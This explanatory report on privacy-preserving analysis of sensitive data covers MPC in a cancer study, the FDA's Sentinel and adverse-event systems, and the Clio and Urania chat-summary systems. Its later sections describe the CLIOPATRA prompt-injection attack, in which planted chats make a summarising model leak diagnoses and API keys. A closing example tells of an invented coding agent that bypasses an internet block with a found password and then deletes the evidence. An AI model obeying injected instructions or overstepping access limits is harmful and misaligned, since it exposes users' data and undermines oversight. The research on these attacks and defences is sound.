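The pooled results were encouraging, with tumours shrinking or disappearing in 48% of patients, a median survival of 19 months and no severe side effects. But even 48 patients were too few to answer some questions. The tumour disappeared in five of the ten patients who received the highest doses and in only five of 36 others, yet the researchers did not consider the link with dose proven.

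### Three servers and a statistics tool

Each hospital had a server, and the university LMU Munich ran a third as a neutral party. All three used Sharemind, commercial MPC software from the Estonian company Cybernetica. The doctors ran a short script that converted their records to an agreed spreadsheet format and sent them to their hospital's server through Federated Secure Computing, an interface the LMU team had built for people with no training in cryptography. The server split every value into secret shares, distributed these among the three servers and wiped the original from its memory. *‘Secret Shares’ of Patient Health Data Enable Secure Multiparty Research* (Borfitz, 2024) reports that this took the team in Rome less than 20 minutes.

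A researcher at LMU then ran commands in Rmind, Sharemind's statistics tool, which returns averages, medians and counts but does not show any single patient's entry. A summary can still expose someone in a group this small. For example, the published age range of 38 to 91 gives the exact ages of the youngest and oldest patients.

Rmind is more flexible than SCRAM, whose users must choose every total before they enter any data. The LMU researcher could pick subgroups after the upload, because the servers still held every patient's record as secret shares. For example, to count the women who reported fatigue, each patient has a 1 or 0 for "woman" and another for "fatigue", and the product of the two is 1 only if both are true. The servers have to multiply these hidden numbers for each patient and add up the products.

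Here is one standard way for three servers to multiply, again keeping only the last two digits:

| | Server A | Server B | Server C | Hidden value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 41 | 88 | 72 | 1 |
| Fatigue | 15 | 62 | 24 | 1 |
| Product | 79 | 18 | 4 | 1 |

Each server first passes its two pieces to the next one, so that A also knows C's 72 and 24. Server A then calculates

41 × 15 + 41 × 24 + 72 × 15 = 2,679

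and keeps 79. The others do the same with their pieces, and together they cover all nine products of a "woman" piece and a "fatigue" piece. The results add up to 101, which leaves 1. Real protocols also mix in fresh random numbers at each step.

Server A now holds two of the three pieces of each answer, which still reveal nothing about it. But any two servers together hold all three pieces, so two colluding servers could expose an answer. For a simple sum, all three servers would have to collude.

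This makes it important who ran the servers:

| Party | Role | What the others had to trust it to do |
|---|---|---|
| Munich hospital | Supplied data and had one server | Enter correct data and not combine shares with another server |
| Rome hospital | Supplied data and had one server | The same |
| LMU Munich | Ran the third server and asked the questions | Not combine shares with either hospital, and ask only agreed questions |
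| Cybernetica | Supplied Sharemind | Write software that works as described, since parts of its code are secret |

Ballhausen and colleagues state that the data are secure if the parties don't collude. The privacy of Rome's patients therefore depended on two Munich institutions keeping their shares apart, and the Munich hospital is LMU's own university hospital. This is probably acceptable among friendly research partners, but competing AI developers would want a third party with no ties to any of them.

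### What went wrong in 2019

The Munich team had tried MPC before, with the Charité hospital in Berlin. Each hospital supplied data on 96 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. *A Privacy-Preserving Log-Rank Test for the Kaplan-Meier Estimator With Secure Multiparty Computation* (von Maltitz, Ballhausen and colleagues, 2021) describes their log-rank test, which checks whether two groups of patients differ in survival by more than chance would explain.

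One test took about 20 minutes, compared with milliseconds on a single ordinary server. The processors were busy for less than a tenth of that time and spent the rest waiting for messages to travel the 500 kilometres between the hospitals. Division was the slowest operation because the software had to compute it as a long series of multiplications.

The results were also slightly wrong because the software rounded at each step. In one trial, the test statistic came out as 20.5 instead of 23.3. Both values were highly significant, but von Maltitz and colleagues warn that such errors could sometimes mislead.

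The run wasn't fully private either. The protocol masks the data with a stock of secret random numbers, but the software had only an insecure dummy version of the step that produces them. Both hospitals also saw a combined list of the times when patients died or left the study. Because there were only two hospitals, each could remove its own times from the list and see the other's.

The organisational problems were at least as serious. Ballhausen and colleagues recall that the software was hard to build and manage, and that there was no standard procedure for getting data protection approval. Their cryptography expert left for a government agency immediately after the project. Ballhausen told Borfitz that the single calculation had taken months to complete and that nobody wanted to do a second.

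The later study solved these problems partly by buying finished software and partly by having it do less. Rmind only counted how many patients had survived to each month, and the researchers did the survival analysis in an ordinary statistics program. The LMU researcher therefore saw the combined survival table, which the 2019 protocol had kept hidden. The 2019 protocol was also designed to protect a hospital even if its partner cheated, once the missing step was added, while the later study assumed that everyone would follow the rules. Better technology therefore explains only part of the much shorter computing times.

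### One second of computing and 14 months of preparation

Munich's upload took 0.94 seconds, and Sharemind itself needed only about a quarter of a second of that. Finding the median of a field across both hospitals took 0.85 seconds. The road to the first joint computation was much longer:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | The team proposes the cancer study as a test of its software |
| April 2023 | The hospitals share their data formats |
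| June 2023 | The team brings in the data protection officers and a committee on data use |
| September 2023 | The officers ask for full documentation |
| October 2023 | The team completes 98 pages, and the officers approve four days later |
| December 2023 | The team finishes the servers and tests them on made-up data; Munich uploads its records |
| January 2024 | Rome uploads its records, and the first joint computation follows the same day |

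Ballhausen and colleagues say that ordinary data sharing would also have required most of the steps in the whole project. That is clearly true of the ethics approval and the cooperation agreement. But the hospitals had both by the end of 2020, two years before the 14 months began, and these already allowed them to share pseudonymised records, in which codes replace patients' names.

Much of the remaining work concerned MPC itself. The data protection officers received two technical descriptions of the software, of 25 and 27 pages, which together seem to make up over half of the 98 pages. After the approval, the team spent another two months setting up and testing the servers. The officers would probably have reviewed an ordinary data exchange too, but nobody tried one for comparison, so it is hard to say how many of the 14 months MPC added. A second study could reuse some of the paperwork,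 and the team published its steps partly so that others could follow them.

### Pseudonymised, not anonymous

The team's lawyers considered the participants joint controllers under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which means that the participants decide together why and how to process personal data and share responsibility for it. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, but the lawyers advised against relying on this exemption and recommended treating the secret-shared records as pseudonymised data, which the law covers. The hospitals therefore asked patients for the same consent as they would have for open sharing. Ballhausen told Borfitz that the team could have called the data anonymised but did not want to compromise honest consent.

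Lawyers disagree about this because the GDPR's definition of personal data is open to interpretation. *Multi-Party Computation in the GDPR*, by Helminger and Rechberger, describes an absolute reading, on which data that anyone can link to a person are personal data for everybody, so every secret share of a patient's record is personal data. On the relative reading, whether data are personal depends on who holds them. A server operator with one random-looking share and no realistic way to get the others might hold anonymous data. The paper offers a test that sorts uses of MPC into those that avoid the GDPR, those that help an organisation comply with it, and those with no legal benefit.

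In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice supported a relative view in a case about coded comments that an EU banking authority had passed to a consultancy. The same data can now be anonymous for the recipient and personal for the sender. But the sender keeps all its legal duties, as Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data* points out. The European Commission then included its own interpretation of the ruling in a proposed law, but the Council, which represents the member states, rejected that approach in February 2026 (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2026, *Cracking the Anonymisation Test*).

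The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, also takes a relative view in its draft guidelines of July 2026, EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Even so, they leave hospitals using MPC little room to escape the GDPR:

- An organisation that processes data on a hospital's behalf must treat them as personal if the hospital can identify the patients.
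- An organisation that helps decide the purpose and means of the processing can be a joint controller even if it never has access to the data.
- A contract, such as a promise not to combine shares, can add to technical protection but doesn't count as a legal prohibition.

The advice to the Munich team still looks sound under these rules. The hospitals keep the original records and can identify every patient, and LMU helped design the analysis. AI developers would face the same question whenever an incident report contains users' messages or other personal data.

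### Clinical MPC since the study

Hospitals still use MPC only occasionally. In December 2025, heise asked Ballhausen why it hadn't caught on (*39C3*), and he said that experts consider it secure but very hard to put into practice, and that its future depends mainly on political will. German university hospitals have been introducing a simpler system, DataSHIELD, in which a central trusted party queries the hospitals' databases and returns only summary results.

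The largest clinical use of MPC so far is probably a Dutch study of weight-loss surgery. In *Hospital Transfer Between Primary and Secondary Metabolic Bariatric Surgery in The Netherlands*, Bruinsma, van Schuppen and colleagues (2025) studied how many patients go to a different hospital for a second operation. They couldn't get this number from the national registry, because each hospital gives patients its own codes and privacy law prevents researchers from exchanging social security numbers. Instead, they used MPC to match encrypted family names, birth dates and sexes across 98,409 surgical records. They found 2,382 patients who had had both operations, of whom 275 had changed hospitals.

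The study answered a real medical question, since studies that follow patients within one hospital miss about one in nine of those who have a second operation. But the researchers couldn't tell how many matches they had missed. The patients who changed hospitals were younger and less likely to have high blood pressure, and their age may explain the difference in blood pressure. A regression could have tested this, but the MPC software mainly supported descriptive statistics. A trusted third party hosted the servers, and if it controlled all of them, the arrangement still depended on a steward.

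Bruinsma and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies that had used MPC on medical data from different owners, and both were the Munich team's. Work published in 2026 adds little to this. Zhai and Zhang (2026), in *Clinical research on secure multi-party computation technology for auxiliary respiratory pathogen diagnosis*, processed 1,380 children's cases in an average of 2.3 seconds each, but all three parties to the computation were parts of one hospital. *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2026) presents a method for training a model on several institutions' data and reports tests of the method on benchmark data. *Safeguarding biomedical AI*, an August 2026 review of the field, still uses the Munich–Rome study as an example of MPC across European centres.

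### The same 44 fields

The Munich–Rome study was possible because both hospitals already had the same information in coded form. Each patient's record had 20 fields with fixed categories, such as sex, and 24 with numbers, such as the radiation dose. The doctors graded side effects on one standard international scale and patients' ability to manage daily life on another. The main mismatch was that the two hospitals wrote dates differently, which was easy to fix.

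The Dutch study also relied on common fields, which came from a registry that hospitals must use by law. The US drug regulator requires a shared format before it sends queries to insurers' databases. Without a shared format, Rome might have recorded tumour volumes in a different unit from Munich, and the error would have been as hard to spot as a mistyped loss in SCRAM.

AI developers have no such common record, so somebody would have to read their reports and classify them consistently before MPC could count each kind of failure. In Munich and Rome, doctors had already done most of that work while treating their patients.

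## How the US drug regulator treats claims data and incident reports differently

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses two systems to spot harm from medicines after they go on sale, a division that AI developers might copy. In one, called Sentinel, insurers keep their records and the FDA sends them questions. In the other, patients, doctors and drug makers report problems to the FDA, which gathers the reports in one database.

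### Sending the program to the insurers

Sentinel goes back to a 2007 law that told the FDA to monitor medicines using data on 100 million people. Most of the data are insurance claims, the bills that hospitals, doctors and pharmacies send to insurers. The companies holding them put up "a lot of resistance to sharing data", according to Optum's *Making a difference with real-world data*, an account by one of those companies. The designers therefore settled on federated analytics between organisations, a method that others use on phones. A typical query has four steps:

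1. The FDA chooses a question and a study design.
2. The Sentinel Operations Center, a coordinating centre led by the Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute, writes an analysis program and sends it to the insurers and other data partners.
3. Each partner runs the program on its own records, behind its own firewall, and returns summary results.
4. The centre combines the results into a report for the FDA.

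The Sentinel Initiative reports that, as of October 2025, its network covered 138.7 million people whose insurance was still generating new data and held 1.5 billion person-years of records in all. It also had 541.5 million patient identifiers, far more than the US population, because people who change insurer may get a new one. Their records from before and after the change are hard to join because different companies hold them. The Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) lists 25 safety concerns that the FDA couldn't study there because the records didn't cover patients for long enough. The centre thinks private record linkage, which the Dutch surgical study did with MPC, could help.

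### One format for every insurer

A program written at Harvard can run at every insurer only if they all store their data in the same format. Sentinel's partners therefore convert their records to a common data model, an agreed set of fields and codes. One table lists the medicines each patient collected, for example, and others list diagnoses and procedures. The model also includes the dates when each person was insured, because without them an analyst couldn't tell a patient who had no bleeding from one whose bleeding was billed to a different insurer.

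The centre supplies software that checks more than 900 features of the converted data. According to the Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works*, the first checks look for missing values and the second for contradictions between tables. Staff at the centre then compare the new data with the partner's previous update, and the partner has to explain anything odd. At an insurer, someone with access to the original bills can look up a strange value and correct it before any study uses it. SCRAM's analysts couldn't check firms' losses this way.

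The shared format has drawbacks. Finster, Wenzel and Taghizadeh (2025) point out in *Common data models and data standards for tabular health data* that strict control over a model makes it easier to run the same analysis everywhere but limits the freedom to extend the model. Converting data to standard concepts can also lose information. Sentinel's model does grow, but usually after someone has noticed a need. For example, it added a place for COVID-19 test results in 2020, after the disease had emerged.

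### A question about blood thinners

People with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, often take anticoagulants to prevent strokes, but these drugs can cause serious bleeding. A study of patients aged 65 and over found that one of these drugs, rivaroxaban, had a worse balance of benefit and harm than its competitors. In *Stroke and Bleeding Risks With Non–Vitamin K Oral Anticoagulants*, Bradley, Simon and colleagues (2026) later used a query to examine whether this was also true of younger patients.

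The study's five data partners were four national insurers and one state's Medicaid programme, which covers people on low incomes. The analysis program identified more than 173,000 patients aged 21 to 64 who had started rivaroxaban, apixaban or dabigatran, then looked for hospital stays whose main diagnosis was bleeding or a stroke.

Patients on different drugs already differed in other ways. Chronic kidney failure was almost twice as common among apixaban users as among rivaroxaban users. The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to patients who had taken a drug that similar patients seldom took, so that the groups matched on the recorded characteristics. They then estimated hazard ratios, which compare how quickly events occur in two groups. A ratio of 2 means events occur twice as fast in the first group.

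| Comparison | Gastrointestinal bleeding (95% range) | Stroke (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Rivaroxaban against apixaban | 1.92 (1.54–2.39) | 1.05 (0.77–1.44) |
| Rivaroxaban against dabigatran | 1.32 (0.89–1.96) | 0.61 (0.39–0.94) |
| Dabigatran against apixaban | 1.34 (0.88–2.05) | 1.74 (1.13–2.68) |

Apixaban had the best results. Rivaroxaban users had about 10 gastrointestinal bleeds per 1,000 person-years, compared with 5.4 for apixaban users, and were no better protected against strokes.

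Estimating such a ratio doesn't require pooling the patients' records, and Bradley and colleagues cite a method for doing it without them. The idea is fairly simple if one ignores the weights. Suppose a patient bleeds 40 days after starting treatment, when their insurer is still following 400 rivaroxaban users and 600 apixaban users. If the hazard ratio is *h*, the chance that the patient was taking rivaroxaban is

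400h / (400h + 600)

This chance is 40% if *h* is 1 and 56% if *h* is 1.92. The analysts add up the chances for all the bleeds and find the *h* that makes the sum equal the number of rivaroxaban users who actually bled. For each bleed, they need only the two group sizes and the drug involved. But a row in such a table still describes one unnamed person, such as someone who took rivaroxaban and bled on day 40.

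The study also had the usual limits of claims data. Claims don't show who buys over-the-counter aspirin, which also causes bleeding, and the commercial insurers don't reliably record deaths. Sentinel's ready-made tools couldn't compare three drugs in a single model, so the researchers ran three comparisons. They first tested this method on data from older patients, and the results were much the same as the earlier study's.

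The definitions of bleeding and stroke came from earlier validation work, in which roughly nine in ten of the cases they identified were real. The Sentinel Operations Center still regards reviewing medical charts as the best way to validate such definitions. A query that runs without anyone reading charts may therefore still depend on chart review done years earlier.

### What the coordinating centre still sees

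Sentinel protects data mainly through contractual and organisational measures. Partners remove direct identifiers and normally send only summaries, but they may send person-level data when a question specifically needs it, such as who received a certain vaccine on a certain date. *Developing a PRogram to Educate and Sensitize Caregivers* (Singh, Cocoros and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial on the same infrastructure for which two insurers agreed to send individual records without names to a university. A data use agreement governs how the university may use those records.

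The centre also receives each partner's summary separately, because it adds up the summaries itself, without secure aggregation. The partners can also protect themselves by inspecting the core code, which is public, and by refusing to return a result, as Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Protects Privacy & Security* explains. But the FDA chooses the questions and the centre writes the programs, so the partners depend on both to ask for no more than they need.

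Insurers can probably accept this because the data aren't about their own failures. If an insurer's records contain 50 bleeds, the drug's maker has more to worry about than the insurer. An AI developer that returned a count of its own incidents would reveal to the centre the number it wanted to hide. The centre would then be a data steward for the counts, although it wouldn't hold the reports behind them.

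### More than 32 million reports in one place

The FDA's other system collects reports from people who suspect that a medicine has hurt someone. Patients and doctors report voluntarily, while drug makers must pass on the reports they receive. For years these reports went into the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). On 11 March 2026, the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which replaces FAERS and several databases for other products. *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* (Lakhan, 2026) counted 32,815,201 reports on drugs and related products in AEMS that day.

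A report has coded fields for the product, the reaction, the outcome and the patient's age and sex, and usually a narrative. The narrative may say how soon the reaction began, what else the patient was taking, and whether the reaction stopped when they came off the drug and returned when they restarted it. These details help a reader judge whether the drug caused the reaction. Many reports lack basic information, and 38.5% don't give the patient's age.

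FDA specialists called safety evaluators read the narratives, but they can't give every one the same attention because the agency received about 2.1 million of these reports in 2025, or more than 8,000 per working day. Software helps by looking for unusual patterns. One simple measure divides the share of a drug's reports that mention a reaction by the same share for other drugs. If 4% of the reports on one drug mention liver failure, compared with 1% for other drugs, the ratio is 4 and someone should probably read those reports.

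*Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* (Norén, Donegan et al., 2025) describes how a reviewer then checks whether the reaction is already known, whether another illness or drug could explain it, and whether some reports are duplicates. A patient, a doctor and a manufacturer may all report the same event, and their three reports can look like a cluster of cases. Matching ages, dates and drugs suggest a duplicate, and the reviewer can often tell from the narratives whether it is one.

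Reports normally include contact details, so someone can ask the reporter for missing facts. Manufacturers do much of this follow-up. They must investigate serious, unexpected reactions and send the FDA their findings.

The public can search AEMS by product, reaction, type of reporter, region and year. Updates now arrive in near real time instead of every quarter, according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026). *FDA AEMS*, a briefing by the law firm Reed Smith, notes that the dashboard also gives plaintiffs' experts a new tool in cases against companies. AI developers fear this use of incident data, and unlike drug makers they could avoid it by not joining a voluntary scheme.

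AEMS can't show how risky a drug is, because nobody knows how many people took it without a problem. The arthritis drug Humira has 662,612 reports, the most of any product in Lakhan's ranking, but it is widely used. Sentinel's insurers do know how many of their members took a drug, including those who stayed well.

### From a strange case to a question that can travel

The two systems are most useful in sequence. FDA staff noticed reports of abnormal uterine bleeding in women of reproductive age who were taking anticoagulants, a group that clinical trials had largely missed. These reports gave the FDA a question to investigate using health records. It found that severe bleeding was more common among women taking the drugs and that the risk differed between drugs, and it added a warning to the prescribing information.

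A single case can start this process. The FDA found a published account of an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low during treatment with a beta-blocker, a type of heart drug that doctors also use to shrink certain birthmarks. It then used Sentinel to find out how many children took beta-blockers and how often their blood sugar fell dangerously low. The results, together with other evidence, led to new warnings for all beta-blockers.

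In both examples, someone had to read about the event before anyone could write the query. Analysts can send a program to the data once they know which codes to count, but a report of something unexpected has to reach a person who might recognise it as new. Norén and colleagues cite a review of more than 2,400 possible drug risks identified between 1986 and 2019. Only 2.9% were based on epidemiological data such as health records, and most of those analyses followed up a suspicion raised elsewhere. That review ended before the FDA began routinely searching Sentinel for risks that nobody had suspected.

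### Searching the codes for surprises

These searches use TreeScan, free software that checks thousands of diagnosis codes arranged in a tree, with specific conditions grouped under broader ones. At every level, it compares how often a diagnosis follows the drug with how often it would be expected if the drug had no effect. A few extra cases under each of several related codes may mean little separately but stand out when added together. Because some of so many comparisons will look alarming by chance, TreeScan requires stronger evidence than it would for a single comparison.

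The FDA tried this on three drugs in 2022. For the diabetes drug semaglutide, the alerts included nausea and diarrhoea, which doctors already knew about. For the migraine drug erenumab, one alert concerned a category of brain blood-vessel disease. The FDA retrieved individual patients' treatment and prescription histories and found little reason to suspect the drug. Later searches covered other widely used drugs. By the time of the centre's report, the FDA had investigated alerts from two searches as possible new risks and closed both investigations at an early stage.

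TreeScan is an exception to the pattern because it can search for unforeseen harms where the data is held. But the harm must already have a code, and enough people must have taken the drug. The FDA required at least 25,000 new users for its first three searches. The erenumab alert also shows that the explanation for a statistical pattern may be in individual histories, even when a computer can find the pattern without them.

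Other attempts have produced many false leads. Norén and colleagues describe a British pilot in which reviewers examined about 500 statistical alerts from family doctors' records, dismissed more than 400 at the first check and found no new adverse reactions. So far the method adds little to what people find by reading reports, though it may do better as databases grow.

### When the answer is in the notes

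The FDA also tracks the questions it can't answer with Sentinel's main claims database. Leaving aside certain pregnancy risks, it listed 43 safety concerns between 2022 and 2024 for which the available codes couldn't identify the condition well enough, and 25 that required free text such as doctors' notes. Some appear on both lists. The centre expects that in many cases no improvement to Sentinel will make up for inadequate codes.

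To answer some of these questions, researchers still read individual records. Clozapine, a schizophrenia drug, can cause a dangerous shortage of white blood cells, and the FDA used to require doctors to document regular blood tests. When the FDA reconsidered the rule, claims data showed who took the drug and how often they had tests. To learn more about the patients who had developed the shortage, researchers also reviewed medical charts, using language software to speed up the work. The FDA dropped the requirement in June 2025.

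The clozapine charts came from a smaller network that Sentinel had built for questions like this. In one part of it, four academic institutions provide access to detailed records, including free-text notes, on more than 4.5 million people. The centre chose partners for this network partly because they could share raw data with its researchers under data use agreements. To use the free text, Sentinel has therefore partly returned to trusting a central group with the records.

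The alternative is to send the partners software that reads the notes and returns codes. The common data model has had a table for such codes since 2023. Researchers at Vanderbilt University tested a program of this kind on two tasks, using a score that reaches 1 if the program finds every real case without a false alarm. It scored 0.77 for suicide attempts but 0.31 for sleep-related behaviours. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because rare conditions tend to produce lower ones, but people would need to check the program's results for sleep-related behaviours. In both tests, the researchers had decided beforehand what the software should look for.

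## Summaries of private text by Clio and Urania and the attacks on them

Language models can also summarise text without anyone deciding beforehand what to look for. Anthropic uses them this way to study how people use its chatbot, Claude, because the conversations contain medical, personal and business secrets and are far too numerous for people to read. *Clio* (2024), by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, describes a system in which Claude reads the conversations and analysts see only descriptions of large groups of them. Google researchers followed with Urania, which adds differential privacy (DP). Both systems produce written summaries of free text, whereas SCRAM requires numbers and private set intersection can only match identical items.

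### How Clio works

A run of Clio has six main steps:

1. A small, cheap model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user asked for, in at most two sentences. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other identifying details. Anthropic calls the attribute it extracts a facet.
2. Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Answers with similar meanings get similar numbers.
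3. A standard algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into clusters.
4. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
5. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster, plus some from neighbouring clusters for contrast. It writes a short title and a two-sentence description, again without private details.
6. A model rates each description for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that score 1 or 2.

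Processing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49 at 2024 prices. The team tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they already knew, and it put 94% of them in the right category. It did the same for 84% of a similar set of chats about harmful topics.

Clio can find patterns that nobody listed in advance. In one case, it found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated and found a network of automated accounts producing spam.

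However, Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it switches off the minimum cluster size and the privacy check. A few authorised staff can then trace results to individual accounts and read flagged conversations. Anthropic therefore relies on trusted people to catch particular offenders, as a data steward would.

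### Why Clio has no formal guarantee

Clio's protections are heuristic, meaning they usually work but nobody has proved a limit on what they can leak. Tamkin and colleagues explain that formal guarantees such as DP and k-anonymity are difficult to apply to rich textual descriptions. Under k-anonymity, which is older than DP, each published record must look the same as at least k − 1 others. DP noise must be scaled to the most that one record could change the result, which is hard to work out when the result is a paragraph written by a language model.

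Clio relies on several layers of protection, which its team tested on 5,000 real conversations. A model judged that about 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the extracted answers and none of the cluster descriptions. The same model had correctly classified about 98% of 1,237 test examples, many of which the team had edited to include invented private details. These results are good evidence about ordinary conversations, but they don't cover conversations written to make Clio leak private information.

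### How CLIOPATRA extracts a diagnosis

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked a local copy of Clio with conversations of that kind. Their attacker wants to learn which disease a particular person has mentioned to the chatbot. The attacker knows the person's age, gender and at least one symptom, as well as which models Clio uses and the minimum cluster size, and has a list of 47 possible diseases. The attacker can open a few accounts and read the published descriptions, but has no access to Clio itself.

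The attacker plants chats that resemble the target's, so that Clio puts them in the same cluster. The planted chats also contain instructions to include the target's medical history in the cluster's description. This technique is called prompt injection, and it works when a model follows instructions in text it was only supposed to process.

Clio's minimum cluster size helps the attacker. If the minimum is 50, the attacker plants 49 chats. If the target's chat joins them, the cluster reaches 50 and Clio publishes a description. Otherwise, Clio normally drops the cluster. A published description is therefore probably about the planted chats and one real person.

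In the main test, the researchers mixed invented medical chats with 1,000 real chats from WildChat, a public collection. They attacked 100 medical chats, one per run, and knew one symptom each time. When Clio used Claude models, the best version of the attack named the right disease in 39% of cases. Guessing from age, gender and symptom alone was right in 22%.

Some of the 39% were still guesses, so the researchers also tested an attacker who answers only when a description names a disease. With Claude models, this attacker answered in 17 cases and was right every time. With Qwen, a family of open models, it answered in 65 cases and was right in 98% of them. The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from Qwen, although Anthropic had written Clio's instructions for Claude.

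The attack also extracted API keys, the passwords that programs use to connect to each other, from 56 of 100 chats about building an app. These chats included a request that Claude keep the key exactly as written, which probably made the key more likely to remain after the first step. An incident report about a compromised AI agent could easily contain such a key.

### Which defences helped

The privacy check flagged none of 163 descriptions from which the researchers had successfully extracted a disease. It gave more than half of them the highest privacy score because ages, genders and illnesses are all common. It didn't account for someone already knowing enough about a person to recognise the combination. In a stealthier version of the attack, most descriptions no longer mentioned the person's age, gender or symptoms, so a human checker might have missed the leak too.

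The attack succeeded much less often when Clio analysed more chats. Against Claude models, an attacker who knew five symptoms could extract the disease from 26% of the target chats when Clio analysed 1,000 others. This fell to 8% with 10,000 other chats and 2% with 100,000, because the planted chats were less likely to end up in the target's cluster. When the attacker did get an answer, it was still always correct.

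Fixed labels might also help. OpenAI sorts chats into predefined categories for its own research, and Annamalai and colleagues think this makes it unlikely that an attacker could extract free text, though they didn't test it. They warn that an unusual combination of labels could still identify a conversation. A system with fixed labels would also lack Clio's ability to find unexpected topics.

### Would the attack work on the real system?

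In August 2026, Anthropic (2026) renamed Clio to Anthropic Insights and announced that outside researchers had used it. Teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each received results from about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a privacy audit of these results by a group at Imperial College London. In two weeks, the group couldn't identify any users, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially.

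The audit assumed an outsider who works only from published results. Anthropic had considered an attack using planted conversations but judged it "so difficult that it is far out of proportion to the reward", because the attacker wouldn't know the dates or the question in advance and random sampling would discard most of the planted chats. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the outside researchers, or people they know, could have this information. They also argue that an audit should assume a stronger attacker than the most likely one.

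Sampling makes the attack hard. If a study used one conversation in 100, an attacker would have to plant about 5,000 chats to get 50 into the sample, and the target's chat would have only a 1% chance of being included.

AI incident reports would have much less of this protection. With only a few developers, a steward would probably analyse every report, and all the developers would know the schedule and the questions. A developer that heard rumours of a rival's incident could submit invented reports resembling it. The main deterrent would be that the steward knows who submitted each report.

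### Planted strings in CanaryBench

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested a simpler failure, in which a summary quotes a private detail word for word. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations and planted canaries (made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other strings that are easy to search for) in 60% of them. When the software described each cluster of conversations by quoting examples from it, canaries appeared in the descriptions of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any.

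Mehta then withheld clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and used software to remove private details from the rest. No canaries leaked, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. The removal rules included patterns designed to match the canaries, so the result is little evidence that the rules would catch details in an unexpected form. Mehta points out that such rules would miss a description of someone's actions that identifies them. An unusual sequence of events could identify an AI incident in the same way.

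Clio prompts its models to paraphrase, so the high leakage rate doesn't directly apply to it. Mehta's safer alternative describes each cluster with keywords, as Urania does.

### How Urania gets a guarantee

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, presented the first DP system for summarising chatbot conversations. It works as follows:

1. A model summarises each conversation, and the software turns the summary into an embedding, much as in Clio.
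2. A DP version of k-means chooses the cluster centres, using noise to limit the influence of any one conversation. Each conversation then joins the nearest centre.
3. Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that appear too small.
4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200.
5. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent ones.
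6. A model writes a title and description from these keywords alone.

The guarantee holds because further processing can't weaken DP unless it uses the original data. Even if the model in the last step were careless or malicious, its description would reveal no more about a conversation than the noisy keywords do. An instruction in a planted chat can't reach this model and can only affect which keywords it receives.

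The keyword list needs protection too, since a word on it could be a secret. The researchers therefore either took the words from public chats or used DP to select words that many private chats shared.

### What the guarantee costs

Liu and colleagues compared Urania with their own simplified version of Clio. They ran both on a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured how many of the simplified Clio's topics Urania also found. They also had a language model choose between the two systems' summaries. The total ε below is the sum of the privacy losses from the clustering, the cluster sizes, the keyword counts and the keyword list.

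| Total ε | Topics Urania also found | Times the model preferred Urania |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 91% | Not reported |
| 17 | 72% | 62% |
| 14 | 46% | 65% |
| 8 | 27% | 69% |
| 5 | 8% | 64% |

More noise reduced the number of usable clusters from about 3,700 at ε = 17 to 300 at ε = 5. The privacy guarantee at ε = 17 is very weak, since one conversation could make a result about 24 million times as likely. Even at ε = 5, the factor is about 150.

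Although Urania's summaries were preferred, both systems averaged less than 1.4 out of 5 when a model scored them separately. Urania's summaries could also be too vague to be useful. For example, the simplified Clio put a user's question about whether the chatbot spoke Russian under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would care more about this loss of detail.

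Their own leakage test was also weak. An attacker tried to tell whether one sensitive conversation was among 100. Guessing would score 0.5, and the attacker scored 0.58 against the simplified Clio and 0.53 against Urania at ε = 21. With only 200 runs, the difference between the two systems could easily be due to chance.

Annamalai and colleagues ran a harder test, using CLIOPATRA to attack a simplified Urania whose keyword list included the possible diseases. An attacker who answered only when a description named a disease had always been right against Clio. Against Urania with Claude models, the same approach was right 48% of the time at ε = 25 and 65% at ε = 50. The noise sometimes put an unrelated disease in the description, so the attacker couldn't be sure which diseases were real.

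With Qwen models, however, the attacker was still right every time at ε = 50. When ε is this large, the model can still reveal sensitive data, although Knop and Liu write in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (2025) that Urania's guarantee makes this impossible.

### One incident report as a summary and as keywords

An invented incident report shows what each approach would keep. The outputs below are also invented but follow the style of the real systems.

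| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Original report | On 9 May, our coding agent was repairing a billing program for Larkfield Bank. It needed a software package but had no internet access. It found a password in an old log and used it to start a job on a build server, which did have access. It downloaded the package there, then deleted the record of the job. An engineer noticed four days later. |
| Clio's extracted answer | An AI agent used a password it had found to get around a block on internet access, then deleted the evidence. |
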